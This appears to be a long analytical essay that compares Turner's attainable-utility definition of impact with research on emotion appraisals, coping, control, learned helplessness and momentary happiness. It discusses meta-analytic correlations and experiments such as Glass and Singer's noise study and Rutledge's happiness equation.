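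The 63 emotions do not include felt impact. The closest variable in the data is severity, for which Yeo and Ong list "impact" as a related term, but they class severity as an appraisal, not as a reaction that appraisals might explain. Strong emotion can also occur without much felt impact. A driver can be furious at someone who cuts in ahead and still agree, if asked, that it was no big deal. The table therefore supports Turner's descriptive claim only if we assume that stronger emotion generally means greater felt impact. This assumption is plausible when one person compares two bad events of the same kind, but much less plausible when comparing a person's anger with their grief.

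*Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life* (Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues, 2008) examined how strongly appraisals and emotions are related. To reduce the reliance on memory, 33 people recorded both nine times a day for two weeks. The appraisals came from a theory by Smith and Lazarus that pairs each emotion with a core meaning, such as irreversible loss for sadness. The predicted pairs were more strongly related than other pairs, but no appraisal was related to only one emotion.

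In *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues asked people to describe recent unpleasant situations in which a particular component of anger, such as an obstacle to a goal, was present or absent. No component was necessary or sufficient for anger. For example, people sometimes faced an obstacle without getting angry, and sometimes got angry without one. Defenders of the goal-based view can always reply that the angry person had some other goal, such as being treated with respect. That may well be right, but the theory is hard to test if they can add a goal whenever a result doesn't fit.

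### Ratings of what people could attain

The meta-analysis includes an appraisal called attainability, which has nearly the same name as Turner's quantity. Attainability is a person's judgment of whether they can achieve the situation they want. One team measured it by asking people to what extent they could obtain what they wanted, and another asked whether a situation was achievable or unachievable.

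People's sense of what they can attain correlated only weakly with hope (.12), envy (.06) and admiration (.03). Each figure came from three studies, and only the correlation with envy was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that what people think they can attain has almost nothing to do with how they feel.

Taking it at face value would be a mistake, though, because Turner's definition concerns a change in attainable utility, while these questions concern its level. Someone who has never been able to afford a house and someone who lost the money for one yesterday might both call a house unattainable, but only the second has just suffered an impact. The choice of emotions is also unhelpful, because envy and admiration are reactions to what another person has. Joy, sadness and anger would be better tests, but Yeo and Ong report no attainability results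 for them.

Other ratings come closer in substance. Perceived obstacle is the judgment that something stands between a person and what they want. It correlated .48 with anger, .39 with sadness, .33 with fear and −.33 with joy, though each figure comes from only two or three studies. The effortful success scale includes the statement "If I try hard enough, I can get what I want." This is very close to attainable utility, which assumes that the agent acts well, and the scale correlated .51 with hope in two studies. But the scale also includes an item about whether things will get better, which is nearly the same as hope, so the correlation may partly reflect that overlap.

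A direct test would have people estimate their chances of achieving a goal before and after an event, and separately rate how much they want to achieve it. The experimenter could then multiply the change in chances by that rating and compare the result with how important the event seemed to them.

### Experiments on cause and effect

None of these correlations shows that appraisals cause emotions. Someone who is already in a bad mood may see more obstacles. To rule this out, researchers have to change the appraisal and see whether the emotion changes too.

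The best-known early attempt is the film experiment from Lazarus's laboratory, which Joseph Speisman and colleagues published in 1964. They showed the film to students and airline executives, using a silent version for comparison with the three commentaries. The detached commentary reduced the students' stress more than the one that played down the pain, while the opposite was true for the executives, so the same words did not produce the same appraisal in everyone.

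The measure was bodily, so the result does not depend on how people described their feelings. But the commentaries changed, at most, viewers' beliefs about how badly things were going for the boys on the screen, not what any viewer could achieve. Turner's definition can accommodate that, since people's goals may include the welfare of strangers, and the viewers presumably did not want the boys to suffer. The calm narrator may also have simply calmed people, or the anthropological commentary may have drawn attention away from the painful parts.

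In 1993, Smith and Lazarus instead asked people to imagine themselves in scenarios written to produce particular appraisals, and then to report how they would feel. The results for anger, guilt, fear and sadness broadly followed their theory. This method lets the experimenter control the event precisely, including who caused it and what can be done about it. But people reading about a canceled train may report what they believe an angry person would feel, without being angry themselves.

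In *Appraisals cause experienced emotions*, Roseman and Evdokas (2004) manipulated two appraisals of an actual event in the laboratory so that participants would have real emotions. They varied whether the event concerned getting something pleasant or avoiding something unpleasant, and whether the outcome was certain or uncertain. Participants felt joy when the event served a goal of getting something pleasant, and relief when it served a goal of avoiding something unpleasant. Uncertainty tended to produce hope. Some of the other predicted effects did not appear.

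This experiment comes closer than the others to testing Turner's idea, because the participants' own prospects were at stake. It also shows that gaining a treat brings joy while escaping an equally bad experience brings relief, a difference that attainable utility leaves out because both could raise it by the same amount. The experiment did not address whether the two seem equally big.

In most earlier studies, people with different appraisals had also been through different events, so it was hard to say which explained their emotions. In 2007, Matthias Siemer, Iris Mauss and James Gross put everyone through the same frustrating laboratory task with a critical experimenter. The participants reacted with a variety of emotions, and their appraisals predicted how intense each emotion was. People with similar emotional reactions also tended to have appraised the task in similar ways. Differences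 between events can't explain these results, but the emotions could have come before the appraisals, because the researchers measured the appraisals and did not set them.

Yeo and Ong compared experimental with correlational studies across the whole literature and found weaker results for anger in the experiments. Anger's correlation with goal congruence was −.37 in 16 correlational studies but only about −.15 in five experiments. Its correlation with goal relevance was .32 in 18 correlational studies and roughly zero in five experiments. Sadness and hope showed no significant difference between the two types of study, but there were only two experiments on sadness and three on hope. The single experiment on joy found an effect equivalent to a correlation above .9.

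The anger figures have at least two explanations. One is that researchers cannot ethically do anything very bad to their participants, so little is at stake in a laboratory and there is less variation for an appraisal to explain. This would explain in particular why the goal relevance effect disappeared. Another explanation is that the correlational figures are too high. Both are probably true to some degree, and five experiments are too few to determine how much each contributes.

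It is also unclear which way the effect ran in some of the experiments. Yeo and Ong's comparison combines studies in which researchers manipulated appraisals and measured emotions with studies, such as two by Hemenover and Zhang, in which researchers manipulated emotions and measured appraisals. If making people sad leads them to see a situation as worse for their goals, that is evidence that emotions shape appraisals, which most appraisal theorists accept also happens. For Turner's purposes, it would mean that a person's sense of their own prospects depends partly on how they already feel.

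### Objections to the causal claim

Many questionnaires measure the same feeling twice, once as an appraisal and once as an emotion. Yeo and Ong list an item that measures perceived obstacles by asking people how frustrating they find the situation, and anyone who calls a situation frustrating has practically said they are annoyed. A common item for loss begins "I feel a sense of loss." Ratings of pleasantness have the same problem. They correlated more strongly than goal congruence did with joy (.64), anger (−.42), sadness (−.45) and fear (−.40), probably because people who rate a situation as enjoyable are reporting that they enjoyed it. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that people react to how nice an event is rather than to what it does for their goals.

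The usual question about goal congruence, whether the situation was consistent with what the person wanted, is less vulnerable to overlap because it does not mention a feeling. The weak result for fear also counts against overlap as the full explanation for the correlations, since a general tendency to give gloomy answers should have produced a link with fear too. Still, an upset person may answer any question about their situation based on their mood. The experiments are the best evidence against this objection, though their results for anger suggest that some of the correlation does come from overlap.

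Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, who helped develop an influential appraisal theory, have raised the more basic difficulty that appraisals are, in their view, parts of emotions. Being angry is partly seeing someone as having done something wrong that gets in the way of what one wants. If so, it may make little sense to ask whether the appraisal causes the anger, because the appraisal is part of what anger is, somewhat as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor.

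One way to avoid this problem is to examine the components of anger separately. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) describes a sequence in which a person appraises an event, the appraisal leads to action tendencies and bodily changes, and the person then experiences these changes and may label them with an emotion word. The appraisal can cause the later components even if it is also part of the emotion. The film experiment fits this account because skin conductance is a bodily change, not a judgment. Turner's claim can also avoid being a tautology, provided researchers can measure the feeling of impact separately from the perceived change in prospects.

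In 1980, Robert Zajonc argued that emotional reactions can come before any of the thinking that supposedly produces them. Some of his evidence came from an experiment with William Kunst-Wilson, in which people saw irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each. They then saw pairs made up of one old octagon and one new one. They recognized the old one 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time.

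Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, replied that Zajonc's article had led many readers to misunderstand what appraisals are. An appraisal need not be a conscious thought, as Arnold had insisted twenty years before Zajonc wrote. This seems right as a reading of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. It also means that questionnaires, which supply most of the evidence, will miss some appraisals, because people can appraise events without knowing it. As for the octagons, a faint preference for one shape over another is much weaker than a sense that something matters a lot.

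The speed of emotional reactions raises a further problem for Turner's definition. Attainable utility is the value of the best available plan, and nobody can work out the best plan in the half second it takes to feel alarmed. Many reinforcement-learning programs solve a similar problem by storing a learned estimate of how good each situation is. People may likewise have a rough sense of how well things are going that they update without planning. If so, felt impact would follow changes in that estimate, including mistaken ones.

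### Rival theories

Appraisal theory is one of several approaches to emotion. Angkasirisan (2024) notes in *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* that researchers in each approach tend to use methods that suit their own assumptions. For example, appraisal researchers collect ratings of appraisals, while researchers who believe in innate emotions look for distinctive facial expressions and brain activity. Therefore, even many appraisal studies can't show that appraisal theory is better than the alternatives.

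Researchers in the evolutionary tradition, such as Paul Ekman, hold that natural selection produced a small set of basic emotions, each with its own triggers and expressions. Ekman found that people in many cultures, including isolated groups in New Guinea, could match photographs of faces to six emotions well above chance. Later work has been less favorable to this view. Himba people in Namibia, given no emotion words, sorted photographs of faces into different groups than Americans did. A meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies found no dedicated circuit for each emotion.

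If some emotional triggers are innate, a person could feel strong emotion about an event that does not change their prospects. Someone standing on the glass floor of a tall tower may be terrified while knowing that the glass will hold. An appraisal theorist would say that the fear comes from a fast, unconscious appraisal of danger that overrides the considered one. On either explanation, the fear does not match the person's own best estimate of what will happen to them.

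Psychological constructionists, including James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, deny that there are basic emotions. They argue that people start from general bodily feelings, which vary in pleasantness and arousal, and make sense of them using the context and the emotion concepts they have learned. A person who expects to meet a bear and feels bad about it may construct the experience as fear. On this account, a setback could seem bigger to someone already agitated for an unrelated reason, such as too much coffee, than to someone calm, even if both judge their prospects the same way.

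Supporters of a dynamical systems view move further from the idea that emotions unfold in a simple order. They treat an emotion as a stable pattern that emerges when thoughts, bodily states and circumstances influence one another, and they think people settle into patterns that have helped them pursue their goals. Angkasirisan considers this approach promising but thinks it needs more direct evidence.

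Two other theories center on goals and resemble the mathematics of AI more closely than standard appraisal theory does. Moors, in *Demystifying Emotions*, doubts that emotion is a useful scientific category. She argues that all behavior and feeling, including what people call emotional, comes from striving for goals. In her goal-directed theory, a person notices a gap between their situation and something they want. They weigh the possible ways of closing it by how likely each is to work and how much the result would be worth, then do whatever scores highest. On this account, an angry man shouts at a colleague because, at some level, he expects shouting to get him what he wants, not because a special anger mechanism makes him do it.

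Attainable utility uses nearly the same elements. Say the researcher can either restore a backup or collect new data, plans worth 85 and 50 to her. Moors would use both scores to explain what she does next, while Turner would compare only the higher one with the 90 she had before. The main difference is that Moors also lets people close the gap by giving up the goal or reinterpreting what has happened. If the researcher decides that the conference was never important, the gap is gone. Turner's calculation keeps the original goal fixed, so her loss would still be 5.

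Moors's theory has the same weakness as Turner's, because someone has to say what the person's goals are. The shouting man may insist that he wanted a quiet afternoon and regretted the outburst at once. Moors can answer that the man had a stronger goal at that moment, perhaps to avoid looking weak. Without an independent way to identify goals, that answer is hard to check.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines a reward as anything an animal, human or otherwise, will work for, and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid. Emotions are the states that arise when a reward or punisher arrives, stops or fails to appear. Winning money brings happiness, a bus approaching at speed brings fear, and sailing out of danger brings relief. The intensity of the emotion depends on the size of the reward or punisher. A researcher can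 therefore find out what matters to someone by watching what they work to get, without asking them to rate anything. The drawback is that people sometimes work hard for things they wish they did not want, as some gamblers do.

The account also has a basis in the brain. Rolls argues that the orbitofrontal cortex represents how rewarding something is and learns which sights and sounds predict a reward, while the anterior cingulate cortex helps to learn which actions will obtain it. Many reinforcement-learning programs also learn values and actions separately.

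However, Rolls's theory differs from attainable utility in several ways. He thinks there may be around 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each with its own kind of feeling, so missing out on ice cream feels different from missing out on a friendly touch. Turner's formula needs a common scale to add up these rewards and punishers. Rewards also lose value as people get enough of them. Someone who has just eaten a large meal may not care much when the refrigerator breaks down with tomorrow's lunch inside. Their attainable utility has fallen, because it includes tomorrow, but the food has little reward value for them now.

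Habit creates another gap between goals and emotions. Rolls holds that emotions are strong while a person is acting to obtain a goal and much weaker once the action has become automatic. Researchers can distinguish goal-directed action from habit by making the reward worthless, for instance by letting an animal eat its fill. The animal then stops working for the food if it was pursuing that goal, but carries on if it was acting from habit. If Rolls is right, people may feel little about the routines on which their most important goals depend, at least until something interrupts those routines.

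Rolls also thinks the emotion depends on whether the person can act. Losing a reward leads to frustration or anger if some action is possible, and to sadness if none is. In Turner's formula, what the researcher can do affects only the size of her loss. Rolls claims it also affects which emotion she feels, so two people with equal losses could react quite differently if only one of them could still act.

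## Control and coping potential

Most appraisal theorists would agree with Rolls that people's ability to act affects how they feel, and they distinguish several kinds of ability. Scherer divides control into whether anyone could influence the event and whether this particular person has the power to. For example, a recovery firm might be able to retrieve a researcher's deleted files, but she has no power to recover them this way if she cannot pay the firm.

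Problem-focused coping potential, the ability to deal with the situation itself, does not always require control over the event. A sailor cannot stop a storm but may be skilled enough to get home through it. Problem-focused coping potential also does not guarantee emotion-focused coping potential. A researcher might know exactly how to replace her lost data and still be too upset to sleep.

### Coping as part of attainable utility

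When a person can respond to an event in several ways, Turner's formula uses only the best of them. If the possible responses are worth $v_1$ to $v_n$, and attainable utility was $V_{\text{before}}$ in the baseline, then

$$\text{impact} = \max(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n) - V_{\text{before}}$$

In the deleted-data example, the researcher's loss falls from 40 to 5 if she can restore a backup (worth 85) instead of collecting new data (worth 50). The smaller loss already accounts for her ability to cope, so reducing it again because she copes well would count the backup twice.

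The definition therefore predicts that coping matters only insofar as it affects what a person can still achieve. A second, slower backup adds nothing if the first is certain to work. If the first has a 20% chance of failing and leaving her to collect new data, her attainable utility is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50, or 78. Adding a second backup worth 80 if the first fails raises her attainable utility to 84, even though she will probably never use it.

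Who restores the files also makes no difference to the impact. Suppose the university's technicians restore them overnight without giving her any say, and this also leaves her with 85. The impact is again a loss of 5. She would rate her control very differently in the two cases, and an appraisal theorist would probably expect her to feel differently too. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary people's control while keeping their expected outcome the same.

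Turner described something like coping in *The Gears of Impact* (2019), a later post in his sequence. He suggested that when a plan falls through, a person may feel the loss and then notice that the next-best plan is not much worse, at which point the impact vanishes. The researcher's estimate of her prospects drops from 90 to 50 when she learns that the files are gone, and rises to 85 when she remembers the backup. On this account, part of coping is finding out what one can still do.

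Emotion-focused coping is harder to classify. Staying calm does not restore the files, so on the simplest reading of the definition, it should not affect how big a deal the deletion is.

### Ratings of control and coping

Yeo and Ong included all three judgments in their meta-analysis. The table gives the correlations, with the number of studies in parentheses. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically significant.

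| Emotion | Control | Problem-focused coping | Emotion-focused coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −.32 (40) | −.27 (29) | −.39 (7) |
| Fear | −.30 (18) | −.23 (8) | −.25 (2) |
| Sadness | −.27 (15) | −.08* (11) | −.30 (3) |
| Anger | −.12 (30) | −.24 (23) | −.13* (7) |
| Guilt | −.05* (8) | −.08* (4) | −.21 (3) |
| Joy | .39 (12) | .41 (6) | .41 (1) |

People who felt more in control were less anxious, afraid and sad, and more joyful. Turner's definition can explain this, since people who can influence a situation can usually get more of what they want from it. The result for anger may be weak because two effects partly cancel out. Control makes a setback smaller, but if Rolls is right, being able to act also makes people more likely to get angry than sad.

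Researchers measured "control" in quite different ways in these studies. Some asked whether people could influence what was happening, which doesn't show whether that influence would benefit them. Others asked students whether they could succeed academically, which is close to asking about attainable utility. One scale includes the statement "I feel helpless," which anxious people might well agree with because they are anxious. The results for control with anxiety and with anger also showed signs of missing studies, so the true correlations may be weaker.

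A few studies instead measured whether people thought others controlled the situation. This belief had a small correlation with anxiety (−.15, three studies) and no significant correlation with fear, anger or joy. The contrast with personal control is not clear evidence against the definition, which treats help from others as just as good as helping oneself. People who say that others are in control could mean someone who is helping them or someone who is harming them, such as a kidnapper.

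The correlation between emotion-focused coping and anxiety is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the definition. The ability to bear one's feelings seems to add nothing to what one can achieve, yet it has the strongest link with anxiety. A defender of the definition might reply that avoiding distress is itself one of a person's goals. That is true of most people, but it weakens the theory, because if feeling bad counts as a lost goal, then felt impact depends partly on how bad the person feels, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

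This result also has more ordinary limitations. Only seven studies measured both emotion-focused coping and anxiety, and most of them did not measure problem-focused coping. Asking people whether they can cope emotionally is also very close to asking whether they are anxious. Anxiety, like anger, is not the same as felt impact.

It is also unclear how well people distinguish the two kinds of coping. The two questions Yeo and Ong suggest for future questionnaires are almost identical. One asks whether people were able to cope with the consequences of the event, and the other asks whether they were able to "emotionally cope" with them. Someone answering the first might easily be thinking of their feelings.

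Even with perfect questions, separate correlations could not show which kind of coping matters, because that also depends on how strongly the two ratings correlate with each other. Suppose everyone answered both questions and the correlations with anxiety were still −.27 for problem-focused coping and −.39 for emotion-focused coping. If the two ratings correlated .2, adjusting each for the other would weaken these correlations only slightly, to about −.21 and −.36, which would suggest that both kinds of coping matter. If the ratings correlated .6, the adjusted correlations would be about −.05 and −.30. That would suggest that people's sense of what they can do about a problem hardly affects their anxiety except by making the problem easier to bear.

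Cerin and Barnett (2011) put several appraisals into one statistical model in *Predictors of pre- and post-competition affective states in male martial artists*. They paged 39 tae kwon do and karate competitors at five random times a day, for a week before a major competition and three days after it. Each time, the men rated their emotions on scales from 3 to 15 and named anything that had affected how they felt. They then rated how important and controllable it was and said whether it was desirable.

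Controllability added little once importance and desirability were in the model. Before the competition, men who rated a concern one standard deviation more controllable scored 0.13 points lower on anger and 0.08 lower on fear. By comparison, anger was about 1.7 points lower for desirable events than for undesirable ones. Controllability was not clearly linked to enjoyment at any stage. After the competition, it was modestly linked to lower sadness (−0.19) and disgust (−0.18), but not to fear.

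This is roughly what we would expect if people had already taken their control into account when judging whether an event was good or bad for them. But the test is crude. The men could only call an event desirable or undesirable, so the measure of control may have reflected some of the difference between a minor nuisance and a disaster. They also felt very little anger or fear most of the time, so there was little for the appraisals to explain.

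Control can be misleading when considered alone. The men rated concerns about the competition as more controllable than their other concerns (4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but these concerns went with more fear. The men also rated them as more important. A fighter may have a lot of influence over a match and still be afraid of losing it.

### A video game with a super-power

Researchers have to vary control themselves to learn whether it changes emotions. Leitão, Meuleman and colleagues (2020) did this in *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization*, a study based on Scherer's theory. Twenty-six people lay in a brain scanner and steered a yellow figure around a maze, collecting coins worth 5 points each. The maze also held one monster. Players gained 10 points for touching a good monster, gained nothing for touching a neutral one, and lost 100 for touching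 a bad one. Bad monsters moved slightly faster than the player and never stopped chasing.

The type of monster was meant to vary goal congruence, and a "super-power" available on half the levels was meant to vary coping potential. The player could switch it on by pressing a key. While it was on, good monsters were worth 100 points, bad ones took away only 10, and neutral ones were still worth nothing. After eight seconds a door opened, and a player who did not reach the exit within a few more seconds lost all the points from that level. Each person played 216 levels in the scanner.

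Afterward, the players looked at screenshots and rated each kind of level. They agreed more strongly that touching a monster fit the game's goal when the monster was good. They also agreed more strongly that the player's actions had changed the outcome when the power was available, except with neutral monsters, where they felt they had little influence either way. Players reported more satisfaction with good monsters, more anxiety and frustration with bad ones, and more boredom with neutral ones. Leitão and colleagues described these feelings only by type of monster, so their account does not show whether having the power made anyone less anxious.

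The players' behavior did change with the power, as these averages per level show.

| | Good monster, no power | Good monster, power | Bad monster, no power | Bad monster, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each touch | +10 | +100 | −100 | −10 |
| Touches while facing the monster | 3.96 | 4.33 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Touches from behind | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| Coins collected | 11.97 | 9.44 | 11.82 | 12.17 |
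| Seconds taken to leave once the door opened | 3.58 | 4.14 | 1.84 | 2.06 |

Players ran toward good monsters and away from bad ones. With the power, they touched both kinds a little more often and took longer to leave. They also collected fewer coins when a good monster was worth 100 points, since one touch then earned as much as 20 coins. With neutral monsters, the power did not significantly affect any of the four measures of behavior.

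All of this fits attainable utility very well, which makes the study hard to use as evidence about coping, because the power changed the payoff as well as the player's control. If players switched the power on before touching anything, the averages imply that it was worth roughly 425 points a level with a good monster and 230 with a bad one. A player who felt better with the power might have valued being able to act or just been pleased about the points.

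The brain scans have the same problem. When the power was available, areas involved in planning and controlling movement were more active. When it wasn't, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula were more active, areas that other studies have linked to monitoring uncertainty. In several areas associated with emotion, including the right amygdala and the anterior insula, the effect of the power also depended on the type of monster. Leitão and colleagues took this interaction as support for Scherer's view that appraisals combine to produce emotions, so that a setback feels worse to someone with no power over it.

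However, a touch won or lost 100 points in two cases, a bad monster without the power and a good monster with it, and 10 points in the other two. Testing for the interaction is therefore the same calculation as comparing high-stakes levels with low-stakes levels, so these brain areas may have been responding to how much each touch mattered. The researchers acknowledged that they might have confounded goal congruence with reward, and a check of brain activity suggested that reward alone could not explain those results. But the check doesn't separate coping from the payoff, because the power always changed both.

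The study mainly examined what happens when the different parts of an emotion change together. At those moments, activity rose in the basal ganglia, the posterior insula and areas involved in sensation and movement. The researchers concluded that emotions are closely tied to preparing for action. This gives some support to theories like Rolls's, in which being able to act is central to emotion. The study does not show whether having control makes the same loss seem smaller, and the researchers asked about feelings only after the game.

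### Control with the outcome held fixed

Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer varied people's control over a noise without changing the noise they heard. Participants worked on simple tasks while loud bursts of noise came at unpredictable times. Some could press a button to stop the noise, but the experimenter asked them not to use it unless they had to. Almost nobody pressed it, so both groups heard the same noise.

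Afterward, everyone worked in quiet on some puzzles, a few of them unsolvable, and then proofread a text. The people who had been given the button made several times as many attempts at the unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors. Having the button apparently reduced some of the noise's harmful effects, even though they never used it.

This can be reconciled with the idea that control matters only through what a person can achieve, because a best-plan calculation also gives the button a value. Suppose a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that the noise will stay bearable, a loss of 10, and a 20% chance that it will become awful, a loss of 100. Pressing the button brings a loss of 30, because it lets the experimenter down. Without the button, the expected loss is 28. With it, the participant can press if the noise becomes awful, and the expected loss is 14. The button is therefore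 worth 14 even if the noise stays bearable and the participant never presses it, just as the researcher's second backup was worth 6.

The result therefore counts against measuring impact by what happens to people, but not against measuring it by attainable utility. It may also have another explanation. The participants with the button had in effect agreed to put up with the noise as a favor, and people who have just chosen to cooperate may try harder at the experimenter's next task. Glass and Singer's main results were also about persistence and accuracy, which are different from how big a deal the noise seemed to participants.

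An experiment by William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow in 1989 measured feelings more directly. Twenty patients with panic disorder breathed air containing extra carbon dioxide, which often brings on panic in people with the condition. The researchers told them they could reduce the gas by turning a dial whenever a light was on. The light stayed on throughout for half the patients and never came on for the others. The dial did nothing, so everyone breathed the same mixture. Eight of the ten patients without the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who believed they had control.

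Here the actual change in ability was the same for both groups, and only their beliefs about it differed. This strongly suggests that emotions depend on what people think they can do, as Turner's descriptive claim requires. The result does not show that control matters in its own right, because patients who trusted the dial also expected a better outcome if things got bad.

Suzanne Miller proposed in 1979 that people value control because it limits how bad things can get. In the noise example, the button cuts the worst possible loss from 100 to 30. On her account, people should be happy to give up control to someone who can limit the worst case further, as most of us do when we let a dentist pull a tooth. Her view is close to attainable utility, because in both, control is useful only for what it secures. But Turner's formula averages over everything that might happen, while Miller's account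 gives special weight to the worst case.

Research on learned helplessness provides a stricter comparison. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel. The other, called the yoked dog, had its shocks stop at the same moments, whatever it did. The next day, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to escape, but most of the yoked dogs did not. In 1974, Donald Hiroto found a similar pattern in students exposed to loud noise, which only some of them could turn off.

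Both animals in a pair received the same shocks for the same length of time, so the difference cannot come from how much they suffered in total, but it might come from what they expected. Seligman and Maier originally thought that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did had any effect, and had carried this belief over to the new box. On that explanation, the dogs were wrong about their attainable utility, because they could have escaped by jumping but didn't try it enough to find out.

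Maier and Seligman revised the theory in 2016, mostly because of research on rats, and concluded that the original was backward. Passivity is the animal's unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, driven by the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem. The animal learns that it has control. A circuit running through the medial prefrontal cortex detects that the animal's actions are working and then quiets the brainstem response. When researchers switched off part of this cortex during the shocks, rats with control still turned a wheel to end them, but were later as passive as rats without control. Activating the same area protected rats that had no control.

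These findings are harder to fit to Turner's definition. Rats with the cortex switched off could use the wheel to end the shocks as well as other rats with control, but this did not protect them unless their brains also registered that they were in control. Experience of control even protects rats from later shocks that they cannot escape, when their prospects are no better than those of other rats. A defender could reply that such a rat has learned to expect control and wrongly believes that its prospects are good. This is difficult to rule out because rats cannot be asked what they believe, and passivity is only loosely related to how big a deal something seems to a person. But the research makes it plausible that the brain treats control as a separate piece of information, as appraisal theorists have long assumed.

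### Unused options and the "no coulds" rule

In *The Gears of Impact*, Turner adopted what readers came to call the "no coulds" rule, under which an option affects people's sense of their prospects only to the extent that they expect to take it. For example, people don't feel rich just because they could, in a sense, become rich tomorrow by typing the right numbers into a bank's computer, since they don't know the numbers and won't type them.

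The rule is sensible, but it changes the definition. Turner noted that people seem to judge impact using something closer to a prediction of how things will go, given their own likely behavior, than to the value of the best possible plan. Felt impact would then correspond to the temporal-difference error in reinforcement learning, which is roughly how far a program has to correct its prediction after each step.

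One of Turner's examples shows how large the difference can be. A sad person has a 90% chance of moping in front of Netflix (worth 1), a 4% chance of working (worth 10), and a 6% chance of texting an ex (worth −500). The best plan is to work, so the formula gives 10. The prediction is −28.7, almost entirely because the person might text the ex. If the person's phone dies, they can't text the ex, and the other two options become proportionally more likely. The best plan is still worth 10, so the formula gives an impact of zero. The prediction rises by about 30, so under the second version, losing an option can count as a large benefit.

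Unlike the best-plan formula, the prediction also gives emotion-focused coping a role. Say the researcher with a backup has a 60% chance of restoring it, worth 85, and a 40% chance of panicking and rushing to collect new data, worth 50. Her prospects are then worth 71, so the deletion lowers them by 19 instead of 5. If she were better at calming herself and had a 90% chance of restoring the backup, the loss would be 8.5. The correlation of −.39 with anxiety is therefore compatible with Turner's descriptive claim if that claim concerns what people expect to do, because people who can manage their feelings may actually achieve more.

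However, it becomes harder to say what a person is able to do. If she is unlikely to use the backup, one could attribute a loss of 19 to the deletion, or a loss of 5 to the deletion and the rest to her panic. The prediction gives the first answer and the original formula gives the second. Neither is obviously wrong, and the choice matters a great deal when the harm has made someone less likely to act, as it did with the yoked dogs.

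In the discussion of the post, a reader raised a related problem about someone who is equally likely to host a meetup or go on a long bike ride until a pandemic rules one of them out. The reader suspected that placing any value on having both options would break Turner's rule. Turner replied that being confined is bad for nearly any goal and may also keep a person from their family. This is true of a pandemic, but it doesn't address whether losing one of the two options matters in itself. If the two activities are equally good and nothing else changes, losing one has no impact under either version of the definition. Losing the meetup would have some impact if the ride depended on the weather, because the meetup would then be useful as a second choice.

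People seem to value options for more than this kind of insurance. In 2004, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people play a computer game in which they had a limited number of clicks and earned money by clicking inside three rooms. In one version, a room's door shrank and disappeared if the player ignored the room for too long. Players wasted clicks on keeping all the doors open and earned less. They did so even when they had information about what the rooms paid, and Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggested that players disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility. Neither the best-plan formula nor the prediction gives any value to a room that a player knows to be worse and has no reason to enter. If losing the door to such a room still bothered players, felt impact depended on something besides their prospects in the game.

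## Expectations, adaptation and the point of comparison

The formal impact measures use one of three baselines: the starting state, the world if the AI system had never acted, or the world if it did nothing for one step. People more often compare an event with what they had before, what they expected, or what others have.

These comparisons can even give opposite answers about whether things have gone well. Suppose the researcher has restored her deleted data from a backup, and her prospects are now worth 85 points. They were worth 90 the day before, and she had expected them to reach 95 by now because a colleague had promised to help. A rival team's prospects are worth 70. She is 5 points worse off than she was and 10 worse off than she expected to be, but 15 better off than her rivals.

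What a person had before is much like the starting-state baseline. An expectation is closer to the inaction baseline, because both describe how things would otherwise have gone, but an expectation is a forecast and may be wrong. If the researcher had no backup and did not know that her disk was about to fail, the deletion would feel like a loss of 40, even though she would have lost the data by morning anyway. A gambler who revises her expectations with every spin of the wheel makes something like the stepwise comparison. None of the formal baselines includes what other people have.

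### An equation for momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how expectations affect people's feelings from one minute to the next. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers then fitted this equation to each person's answers:

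$$\text{Happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\,RPE_j$$

Here $t$ is the number of the latest choice and $j$ runs over all the choices so far. $CR$ is the certain reward, if the person took it. $EV$ is the expected value, or average payoff, of the gamble, if the person took that instead. $RPE$ is the reward prediction error, the actual payoff minus the expected value. The weights $w_1$ to $w_3$ show how strongly each of these affects happiness, and $w_0$ is the person's usual mood during the task. The forgetting factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a reward from five choices ago had about 8% of the influence of one that had just arrived.

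Rutledge and colleagues illustrated the equation with an outcome of £0, which should please someone who might have lost £2 and disappoint someone who might have won £2. Suppose expected value has a weight of 4 and prediction error has a weight of 7.

| Gamble | Outcome | Expected value | Prediction error | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £0 | +1 | −1 | 4 − 7 = −3 |
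| Lose £2 or nothing | £0 | −1 | +1 | −4 + 7 = +3 |

On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Total winnings mattered little. Participants began with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but were no happier at the end than at the start.

Two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, gave similar results. In one, the running total stayed on the screen throughout, so people had not lost track of their winnings. In the other, the researchers hid the outcomes of half the gambles, and a promising gamble made people happier even when they never learned how it turned out. Then 18,420 people played a phone version without pay. The researchers divided these players into 92 groups and found the same three influences in every group.

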